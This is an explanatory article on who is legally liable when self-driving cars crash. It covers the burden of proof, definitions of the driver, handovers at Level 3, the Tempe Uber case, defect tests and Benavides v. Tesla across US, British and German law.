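# Liability for Self-Driving Car Crashes: The Burden of Proof, Manufacturer Responsibility and Distributed Liability

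## How crash liability works, and what changes when software drives

The law on self-driving car crashes covers who must pay when a vehicle injures someone or damages something while software is driving it. Most countries built their road accident rules around human drivers, who had to carry insurance that paid when they crashed through carelessness. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. When such a system is driving, there is no careless human driver to blame, so it is no longer obvious whom the victim should claim against or what they must prove.

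Few crashes involving automated driving systems have been reported so far. Between July 2021 and December 2023, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, received 508 reports of crashes involving vehicles with these systems, including four with serious injuries and 20 with minor ones, according to *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* by the legal scholar Morgan. Morgan cautions that companies had to report a crash whether or not the system was switched on, and that the number of reports is not the same as the number of crashes. Automated cars may well turn out safer than human drivers, though some pedestrians will still be hit and have a claim. By March 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 71 million miles without a driver, and its data showed 93% fewer pedestrian collisions than human drivers had in the same cities, according to Nolo's public guide *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car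 Crash?* (2025).

In a hypothetical crash, a self-driving car is driving through a city late at night when a pedestrian steps into the road. The car brakes too late and hits her, and her medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million. The case resembles a real crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Morgan recounts that an Uber test vehicle there killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle, after its software had repeatedly misclassified her and failed to predict her path.

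### The claim against a human driver

Suppose first that a person had been driving. The pedestrian would sue in negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. It is the commonest example of a tort, a wrong for which the victim can claim money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what she would ordinarily have to prove in the United States:

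- The driver owed her a duty. This is easy, because motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care.
- The driver breached it, for instance by looking at a phone and braking later than a careful person would.
- She suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises.
- The breach caused the injury. It would not have happened but for the late braking, and the link between the two is direct enough, which typically means that the driver could have foreseen the harm.

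Most of the argument would be about whether a careful driver would have braked sooner (the second point) and whether braking sooner would have spared her (the fourth).

The pedestrian carries the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. The standard of proof, which is how convincing her evidence must be, is modest in civil cases. English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it a preponderance of the evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for US federal juries, a claim need only be "more probably true than not true". If the evidence on a point she must prove is evenly balanced, she recovers nothing, rather than half her damages. A California jury that cannot decide either way must find the point not proved, under the instruction reproduced in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Civil Jury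 Instruction CACI 200 Obligation to Prove* (2023).

In practice, the claim is easier to prove than it sounds. Morgan writes that "reasonable care" has become a demanding test in England and Wales. A learner must drive as well as an experienced, skilled and careful driver, so some people are negligent even when they do their best. Courts moved in this direction once insurance was compulsory and everyone involved knew that the driver would not pay personally. The result leans towards strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

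Most claims settle before trial because insurers can usually work out who was at fault using rules of thumb. When a case does go to trial, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses but rarely call experts, since judges treat fault on the road as a matter of common sense. This keeps down the cost of resolving a very large number of mostly small claims. If the driver is uninsured or can't be found, a fund paid for by the insurance industry compensates the victim. But compensation, even from the fund, still requires a negligent driver.

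### When the human stops being the driver

Whether a car still has a human driver depends on its level of automation, usually classified on the six-level scale in SAE International's engineering standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Levels 0 to 2 the human drives and the car at most helps, with steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2. Tesla's Autopilot is an example of this driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system does the driving. A Level 3 system needs a human ready to take over on request; Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first that US consumers could buy, handles heavy traffic at up to 40 mph. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's robotaxis use, needs nobody on standby but works only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed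 for. A Level 5 car could go anywhere in any conditions, which remains hard to achieve (Božović, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, 2026). The most important distinction for liability is between Level 2, where the human supervises the system, and Level 3, where the human is relieved of driving. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the wording "You are not driving" for Level 3 and above, even for a person in the driver's seat.

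An automation level applies to the feature in use at the moment, not to the car, so one car can be at Level 2 on a side street and Level 3 on the motorway ten minutes later. The level depends on the role the design gives the human, not on what the human actually does. SAE International notes that someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The levels are also engineering categories, and *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, notes that "driving" may have a wider meaning in law.

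### The same crash without a driver

If the car is at Level 4, nobody has a duty to watch the road. The pedestrian can still show that she was injured and that the car hit her, but duty and breach are harder to establish. The car owes her no duty because it is property, and only persons (human beings or companies) can commit a tort. She also cannot hold a company liable through its driver. When an employee crashes a company car on company business, the employer is liable because the employee was negligent, and here there is no such employee.

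The insurance fails too, because an ordinary motor policy covers somebody's liability, and the insurer owes nothing if nobody is liable. In its explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), the British government acknowledged that a victim of a failure in the vehicle itself might have no recourse except to sue the manufacturer. The Act makes the insurer pay first instead. California and Nevada require $5 million of liability insurance for highly automated cars, according to Nolo, far more than an ordinary motorist must carry. But the pedestrian still has to establish that someone is liable before that insurance pays her.

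This gap is widest in countries that base road claims on the driver's fault. Other countries already impose strict liability for motor accidents, often on the keeper, meaning the person or firm that holds and uses the vehicle. A pedestrian there can claim against the keeper whether a person or a computer was driving.

In a fault-based system, her main remaining option is a claim against the firms that made the car. Product liability law makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. It protects third parties as well as buyers, so she need not have bought the car (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014). In the usual form of the claim, she must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused her injury, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless.

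Lawyers call a manufacturer's liability for defective products strict liability, but an injured person must still prove a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings. Braking late is not in itself a defect, and courts have several competing tests for what is. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) proposes holding the manufacturer liable whenever the system does worse than a careful human would have done in the same conditions, which would make the claim similar to one against a human driver. The requirement that the defect exist at the time of sale is also hard to apply if the software that braked late arrived in a later update.

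She could also sue the manufacturer for negligence, but she would have to prove that its engineers or managers were careless, perhaps years before the crash.

Either way the claim has become expensive. Morgan's judgement is that claims against makers involve more legal hurdles than a claim against a driver, need complex expert evidence, and are simply not viable for the low-value cases that make up much of motor litigation. A loss of $1 million may justify hiring software experts. If the same late braking had broken her wrist, it probably would not. Some manufacturers have promised publicly to accept liability when their cars cause an accident, which helps, though a promise is a thin thing to build a compensation system on. Manufacturers also settle, and then the public learns little about what a court would have decided. Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash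 involving Full Self-Driving*, reported one such case, over a death in Arizona in 2023. (Full Self-Driving, in the version on sale to drivers at the time, was driver assistance despite its name.)

### Who else may be responsible

Parties other than the manufacturer may also be liable. Nolo lists operators, owners, software developers, maintenance firms and other road users, and Atkinson (2020), in *Autonomous cars*, expected lawsuits to involve suppliers and mapping agencies too. The main possibilities for the pedestrian's crash are listed below.

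| Party | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Occupant | Ignored a request to take over (Level 3), or tampered with the system |
| Keeper | Failed to install a safety-critical update |
| Fleet operator | Sent the car out in weather it could not handle |
| Remote assistant | Gave a stopped or confused car bad guidance from a control room |
| Manufacturer | Placed a sensor where it could not cover the kerb |
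| System developer | Released software that recognised pedestrians poorly in the dark |
| Parts supplier | Delivered a faulty camera or radar |
| Repairer | Refitted the windscreen and left the camera out of line |
| Road authority | Left the street lamps broken |

One firm can fill several of these roles. Waymo develops its driving system and runs a fleet, but it buys the cars from other manufacturers. In some cities, customers hail Waymo cars through Uber's app, and Nolo suggests that Uber could be liable too.

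The first row needs qualifying at Level 3. If the car asks the occupant to take over and the occupant is busy with a phone, the pedestrian can sue the occupant much as she would a driver. If the request comes too late, responsibility probably moves to the maker. Morgan also raises a fairness concern about people who supervise a system, since someone who is only watching may be physically unable to grasp a situation and react as fast as someone who is driving. The law already holds learner drivers to a standard they personally cannot meet, but holding supervisors to one that no human can meet seems much harder to defend.

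The pedestrian must prove her case against each defendant separately before a court divides the responsibility, as the Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability* stresses. Some of the defendants she sues may therefore pay nothing.

### Sharing the loss

Suppose she manages it, and the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the manufacturer for a poorly placed sensor, 30% to the repairer for a misaligned camera, and 10% to the pedestrian herself for crossing against the signal. Dividing responsibility by percentages is called comparative fault, and it cuts her award to $900,000. British lawyers call the reduction contributory negligence. In the United States, that phrase usually means an older, harsher rule, still used in a few states, under which she would recover nothing because she was 10% at fault.

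How she collects the $900,000 depends on where she is. Under joint and several liability, she can demand all of it from either firm, even one whose part in the accident was tiny, so if one firm is insolvent, the other bears the loss. The law firm Kennedys warns defendants about this rule in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share, so she bears the risk of insolvency and loses $300,000 if the repairer is bankrupt.

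Many US states mix the two. In Texas a defendant pays only its own percentage unless it bears 50% or more of the responsibility, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a summary by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. The manufacturer could therefore have to pay the whole $900,000 there, while the repairer would pay at most $300,000. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, according to the law firm White and Williams. If $600,000 of the pedestrian's loss were economic, she could collect at most $660,000 from the repairer. That is $540,000 for the economic loss, after subtracting her own 10%, plus $120,000 for the repairer's 30% share of the other $400,000.

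Recourse is the right of a party that has paid more than its share to recover money from the party responsible. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) points out that people often confuse the forms of recourse. Contribution is a claim between parties who are both liable, such as a manufacturer's claim against a repairer. Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid take over the claim of the person it paid. Indemnity shifts the entire loss to another party, as when a dealer who merely sold the car recovers everything from its maker.

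Many US states have adopted some or all of a 1955 model law in which a "pro rata" share means an equal one, as Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains. Under that rule, a manufacturer that had paid the full $900,000 could recover $450,000 from the repairer, even though a share based on the repairer's fault would be $300,000.

### Compensation, fines and punishment

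All of this is civil liability. The money goes to the pedestrian, mainly to compensate her for her loss, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not."

Whether police can ticket a driverless car does not affect whether its victims can sue. A traffic fine is an administrative matter between a public authority and whoever is responsible for how the car drives, and the pedestrian receives none of it. Under the law that Nolo described in 2025, California police could not ticket a car with no driver. A new statute, effective summer 2026, lets them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. Texas and Arizona already let police cite the owner of the automated driving system. A citation might help the pedestrian as evidence that the car broke a traffic rule.

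Criminal law aims to punish, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Serious offences usually also require a blameworthy state of mind, which is hard to find when software was driving. In 2022 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed separating the question of punishment completely from that of compensation. If a car drove in a way that would be criminal for a human driver, a regulator would take the matter up with the company responsible for the vehicle. The injured person would claim from the insurer without having to prove fault.

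## Who the law treats as the driver

A human driver must have a licence, be sober and stop after a crash, and is the one who gets the speeding ticket and pays damages for carelessness. When software does the driving, the law must reassign or drop each of the driver's legal responsibilities, including some that are easy to overlook. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the British rule that a driver must make sure children wear their seat belts. Without a driver, the car could check the belts and stop if one is undone, or the duty could pass to the nearest responsible adult, who may only be a passenger.

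Legislatures have mostly dealt with the absence of a human driver by defining some person, firm or machine as the driver. They disagree about which one it should be and how many of a driver's duties it should have. The scope of those duties matters more to the pedestrian in the hypothetical crash, because a rule about who gets a traffic ticket does not settle her claim.

### The software as operator: Texas and Arizona

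Under *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a section of Arizona's transport code, an automated driving system, when engaged, is "considered the driver or operator" of the vehicle "for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws". Ticketing software would have no practical effect, so a firm that wants to run cars without a human driver must first sign a statement accepting that it may receive the citation.

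Texas used to have a similar rule. *S.B. No. 2205*, passed in 2017, made the owner of the driving system the operator "solely for the purpose of" checking compliance with traffic law. *S.B. No. 2807* replaced that rule in September 2025. Now the system itself "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of" traffic-law compliance. Citations go to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the firm that holds the state's authorisation.

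The change from "solely" to "including" could matter a lot in court. Arizona's definition is limited to traffic and motor vehicle laws, so a judge hearing the pedestrian's negligence claim is free to decide who, if anyone, was driving. The Texas wording implies that the system is also the operator for other, unlisted purposes. Someone sitting in the car could argue that these include negligence, and that the careless operator was therefore the software. The pedestrian gains nothing if that argument succeeds, because she cannot sue software.

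Neither legislature settled who is at fault for the system's mistakes when an injured person claims compensation. A court could attribute them to the owner, the fleet operator or the system developer, or to nobody, in which case the injured person would have to return to product liability. The same uncertainty applies to traffic violations. In many American states, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, but when a computer breaks the rule, it is unclear which company that evidence would count against.

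Texas has a smaller gap at Level 3. The 2025 law extended the definition of an automated driving system to Level 3, but the provision on citations covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car follows too closely while a computer is operating it, the provision doesn't specify who gets the ticket. After a collision, the duties to stop and help fall on the vehicle, on someone acting for it, or on any human driver. An Arizona bill introduced in 2026, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, would instead treat the manufacturer or operator listed in a state registry as the driver. That would at least identify a party the pedestrian could sue, though the bill still limits the designation to traffic law.

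### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves the human with most of a driver's duties but removes the blame for how the car drives. The vehicle first needs official authorisation, which it can get only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Driver assistance fails this test however well it works, because it depends on someone watching.

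Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a firm or person with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps meeting the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport, in its call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, expects the entity to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and pay any penalties.

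The authorisation also puts each self-driving feature into one of two classes. A "no-user-in-charge" feature does not need anyone on board who could drive, but a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The other class needs a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under Part 2 of the Act, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. In other respects they are still the driver, so they must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in the driving seat. They may watch the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone.

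The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user chose to leave. Someone who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions loses the immunity, and it ends if the user fails to take over in time.

When an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, the government can pursue the self-driving entity instead. According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), it can impose a financial penalty or issue a redress notice, which may require the firm to compensate road users. Those road users can then recover the money as a debt. It is unusual for a regulator's sanction to compensate victims in this way, though the pedestrian's main route to compensation would still be the insurer, which pays first under the 2018 Act. Firms that give regulators false safety information, or withhold information they must supply, commit a crime. The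 crime is more serious if somebody then dies in the kind of incident the missing information would have revealed.

Almost none of this protects or binds anyone yet. By July 2026, most of the Act was still waiting for detailed regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The main parts to have taken effect are:

- an extension of older offences to cover tampering with driving software and fitting unsuitable software, since 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records;
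- a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, since 15 May 2026.

From 7 January 2027, firms may no longer use words such as "self-driving" to market vehicles that are not officially recognised as self-driving. Authorisation cannot begin until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft closed only in September 2026. At the end of 2026, Britain therefore has no users-in-charge, and nobody can rely on the immunity. The government aims to implement the Act in full from the second half of 2027. Sartor and colleagues note that, under Highway Code guidance in place since 2022, people are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives in a valid situation. That guidance does not give them immunity from prosecution.

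### Germany's technical supervisor

In Germany, a technical supervisor in a control room replaces the driver. According to the government's bill before the Deutscher Bundestag for the 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles, European vehicle-approval rules had always been based on a person driving. The law lets vehicles run without a driver in approved areas, provided that each has a technical supervisor. The Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and can authorise driving manoeuvres.

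Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. The car stops and proposes the manoeuvre, the supervisor assesses it, and the car carries it out if the supervisor approves. The supervisor never steers. The advisory firm Rödl & Partner says the supervisor takes the driver's place but may only approve or specify manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off. Under amendments set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*, the keeper must ensure that the supervisor's tasks get done. A separate German regulation does treat people who steer a car remotely as drivers.

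A supervisor who approves a foolish manoeuvre, or ignores a warning to deactivate the car, could be liable for that carelessness. But in the pedestrian's case the car braked a moment too late, and nobody in a control room would have had time to act. This gap is tolerable in Germany because the keeper is strictly liable to the pedestrian anyway.

For Level 3 cars, the German rule is almost the opposite of the Texan one. Since 2017, a person who switches on the system and uses it to drive has counted as the driver, even when not steering. They may turn their attention away from the road but must stay ready to take over without delay, on request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

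### A handover, second by second

These differences matter most during a handover. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) explains that part of the distinctive challenge of Level 3 is making sure the human is available when needed.

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while the woman in the driving seat watches a film on the built-in screen. As the car approaches roadworks that its system cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, which the British Act calls a transition demand, and the film cuts out. Under UN Regulation 157, a technical standard for automated lane-keeping, she has at least ten seconds to respond, during which the car covers about 280 metres. If she does nothing, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

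The table shows who would be responsible for how the car drove, depending on when it hits someone. The British column assumes the Act is fully in force.

| Moment of the crash | Texas and Arizona | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 7: the system is still driving | The system is the operator | The self-driving entity; she is immune | She is still the driver, and at fault if she should already have reacted |
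| Second 9: she has just taken the wheel | She is, as the human now driving | She is, unless the car left her an impossible situation | She is the driver, and at fault if she drove carelessly |
| Second 13: she has not responded | The system is still the operator | She is, unless the car handled her failure to respond unsafely | She is the driver, and probably at fault for not taking over |

British law is clearest about second 7. The Act requires authorisation rules designed to keep the car driving safely and legally throughout the transition period, so she can use all of it. German law requires her to act without delay but does not specify how many seconds she has. A court would have to decide whether seven was too many, and whether a ten-second minimum written for the car also sets the standard for the person inside it. An Arizona bill on autonomous vehicles is similarly vague, defining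 a request to intervene as a notice that the human should "promptly" start driving.

At second 9, the American statutes no longer apply, because they cover a system only while it is engaged. They have no rule for a crash that the software helped cause and the human failed to prevent. The British immunity extends a little beyond the handover. A driver who has just taken over commits no offence if the cause was something the car did while she was user-in-charge and her own driving afterwards met the standard of a careful and competent driver.

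By second 13, she has lost the immunity unless the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance by stopping in a fast lane. To claim the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. If she argues instead that the car failed to respond safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Texas, by contrast, ignoring the request does not make her the operator, though a court could still find her negligent.

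The British rules in this example concern offences. In *Automated Vehicles Act*, the law firm Shoosmiths describes the user as also liable for accidents once the transition period ends, but the section that removes the immunity deals only with offences. Ordinary negligence law would determine whether she owes compensation. The victim could claim from the insurer either way.

Britain has not yet set the length of its transition period. The Act leaves it to later rules, and the Department for Transport was still asking for views on a minimum in its call for evidence. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems sets no minimum either, and leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice in its safety case. A manufacturer could therefore propose when responsibility passes from the self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer itself, to its customer. A regulator would have to approve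 the length, but the manufacturer has an incentive to keep it short.

Ten seconds may be too short for some drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and generally longer when they had been doing something else. Some people would miss a ten-second deadline without being careless. The British rule would still end their immunity, although a prosecutor would then have to prove the offence itself.

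### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Her job was to watch the road and intervene if the experimental software went wrong, rather than wait for a takeover request. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before it. Vasquez had been looking down and looked up about a second before the crash.

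The board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

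A prosecutor from a neighbouring county reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 she announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but gave no detailed reasons. Much of the reason is probably that a homicide prosecution requires a blameworthy decision that caused the death, and at Uber the relevant decisions were spread across engineers and managers over many months. The company could also point out that it had employed someone specifically to prevent such a crash.

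The prosecutor recommended further work on what Vasquez could have seen. In 2020, a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges.

Arizona adopted its current definition later, in 2021, and it might not have protected her. It treats the system as the driver under traffic and motor vehicle laws, but negligent homicide is an offence under the general criminal code.

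### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes outcomes like this one in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame, which protects the technology and the firm behind it.

Elish argues that automation shifts control from operators towards systems and their designers, while ideas about responsibility change more slowly. After an accident, people still look for whoever was at the controls, even if that person had little real power over what happened. Her main examples are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots in a confusing situation that they failed to control.

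The Tempe prosecution fits the argument in an important respect, because only Vasquez faced charges even though several of Uber's choices had made her the last protection against a software error. Her job was also one that people do badly, since it meant hours of watching a machine that seldom needed help.

But Vasquez differs from the Air France pilots, who were trying to save the aircraft. She was paid to watch the road and did not, and police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, so some of the blame was hers. She also did not bear all the consequences. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. The theory describes the criminal case better than it describes who paid. Civil courts can also hold a manufacturer liable alongside the driver, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when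 it put part of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla and part on a distracted driver.

It is also unclear whether the company would have faced charges if the seat had been empty. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise later paid a criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report, not for how its car had driven.

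The British immunity would take some of this pressure off ordinary users, but not off safety drivers. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if its driver is watching the road in order to intervene, so that driver cannot be a user-in-charge. London's first robotaxis have safety drivers of this kind. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying passengers on 3 September 2026 under ordinary private hire rules, when nobody in the city had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) explains that a driverless service there would need a government permit and the consent of the city's transport authority. For now, each car has a licensed driver who must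 be ready to intervene and who remains legally responsible even while the software is driving.

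## Proving that a driving system was defective

With no careless driver to sue, the pedestrian in the hypothetical crash has to show that the car was defective. American product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary. Florida is a good example because of *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly liable in 2025 for a death involving Autopilot. Autopilot is driver assistance, not a self-driving system, but Judge Beth Bloom had to apply the ordinary rules on defects to software that steers and brakes.

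The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) summarises those rules. What the claimant must show depends on whether the defect lies in how the particular car was made, in its design or in its warnings.

### What counts as a defect

A car has a manufacturing defect if it left the factory different from its design, for instance with a camera fixed at the wrong angle. This is the easiest kind of defect to argue, because the manufacturer's specification sets the standard. Software rarely has this kind of defect, since every car gets the same copy. If the car that hit the pedestrian braked late because of code the developer meant to ship, the whole fleet has the same fault, and the dispute is about the design.

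The claimants' lawyers in *Benavides* argued that mistakes in developing artificial intelligence might count as manufacturing defects, and asked the judge to leave the question open because experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. Judge Bloom called the argument "specious". The claimants still had to show that this particular car differed from what Tesla intended, however new and complex the technology was, and they had no evidence that it did.

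Failure to warn is a separate ground for liability. Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over warnings that someone else should have received, so the pedestrian may have a claim even though she never saw the owner's manual. The claim is less useful if the car was a robotaxi, which has no driver to warn, but she might still argue that the manufacturer should have warned the fleet operator that the system recognised people poorly on unlit streets.

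Most of her case would concern the remaining type of defect, a defective design. Florida has two tests for this, and a claimant may rely on either or both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. The pedestrian would argue that everyone expects a self-driving car to stop for a person in the road. That argument would be strong if the car had hit someone standing in plain view, but it is weaker for someone who stepped out at night, because few people have a clear idea of how many tenths of a second a computer needs to react. Advertising can help her case by raising people's expectations.

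Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff therefore needs an engineer who can identify the alternative, which might be an extra sensor, a lower speed on dark streets, or software that brakes even when it is less certain that the object ahead is a person. The manufacturer will reply that each of these has drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes on weaker evidence will also brake for shadows and plastic bags, and the car behind may run into it. The design also does not have to be the safest possible, as long as it is not unreasonably dangerous.

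### Late compared with what?

Whether the car braked "too late" depends on what it is compared with. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian becomes visible 25 metres ahead, and it needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on. The delays in this table are invented, but the outcomes follow from them.

| Driver | Delay before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own system | 1.2 seconds | Hits her at about 31 km/h |
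| A careful human | 1.5 seconds | Hits her at about 42 km/h |
| An alternative system | 0.5 seconds | Stops about 4 metres short of her |

The car did well compared with a careful human, so the claimant would lose under the careful-human standard that Sartor and colleagues propose. She might win under the risk-utility test, because the car did badly compared with the alternative system.

Comparing an automated system with a careful human driver sometimes helps the victim rather than the manufacturer, because these systems can fail at things that people find easy, as Uber's software did in Tempe. The victim can then explain the failure to a jury by that standard without analysing the software. Florida's tests do not mention a careful human driver, but jurors may well have one in mind when they decide what a consumer would expect.

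If the plaintiff relies on the alternative system, the parties will next argue over whether anyone could have built it. A rival car already on sale with a half-second delay would be good evidence that the manufacturer could have done the same. A laboratory prototype would be much weaker evidence. A Florida statute tells the jury to consider the state of the art when the product was made, not when the injury happened. That rule suits a product that stays the same after it is sold, such as a ladder, better than a car whose software changes every few weeks.

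I expect the comparison with a feasible alternative to be the most revealing, because it addresses what the manufacturer could have done about this crash. It is also the most expensive comparison to prove.

### Whether a good safety record is an answer

A manufacturer can be liable for a crash that a better driving system would have avoided, even if its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Similarly, a motorist who carelessly hits a pedestrian has to pay even after thirty years of clean driving. In its defense, a manufacturer might cite a figure like Waymo's 93% fewer pedestrian collisions. Suppose a fleet hits seven pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have hit 100. If a software change would have spared two of the seven and caused no new crashes, the fleet's good record is a poor defense against those two people's claims.

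The fleet's record matters more if the proposed change has side effects. If the change would have saved two pedestrians but caused three other collisions through needless braking, then the manufacturer's caution about braking helped make the fleet safe. The risk-utility test lets a jury weigh this tradeoff.

In the motion it filed after losing the *Benavides* trial, Tesla (2025) argued that almost any safety feature, "from the seatbelt on up", may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If manufacturers must pay whenever a feature emboldens a reckless driver, they may stop offering such features. This argument has some force for a feature that makes driving safer on average. But the manufacturer has to show that it does, and the claimants in *Benavides* disputed the safety figures that Tesla published for Autopilot.

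### Linking the defect to the injury

The pedestrian must also show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in causing her injury. In Florida, she needs expert evidence to prove a design defect.

In the example, an alternative that cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to 0.5 would clearly have made the difference. One that cut it to 1.1 seconds would not have prevented the crash. The car would have hit her at about 27 km/h instead of 31, and her experts would have to show that the extra speed made her injuries worse. (Courts sometimes infer a defect without direct proof, which eases the burden a little.)

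The defect doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. *Benavides* turned largely on this rule.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary*, a faculty post from the start of the trial. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 mph until McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

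Then he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the car went straight through. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He accepted that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs. If he had looked up, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

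The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them or apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. Just over a minute earlier, the display had shown him a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

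### What the judge let the jury decide

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw the case out before trial. At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the claimants. On 26 June 2025 she threw out some of the claims and let the others proceed.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Trial | Experts could link Autopilot's design to McGee's inattention |
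| Failure to warn | Trial | The danger of relying on Autopilot was not obvious, and the manual may have been hard to reach |
| Manufacturing defect | Dismissed | Nothing showed that this car differed from its design |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | The victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla told them |
| Punitive damages | Trial | A jury could find reckless disregard for human life |

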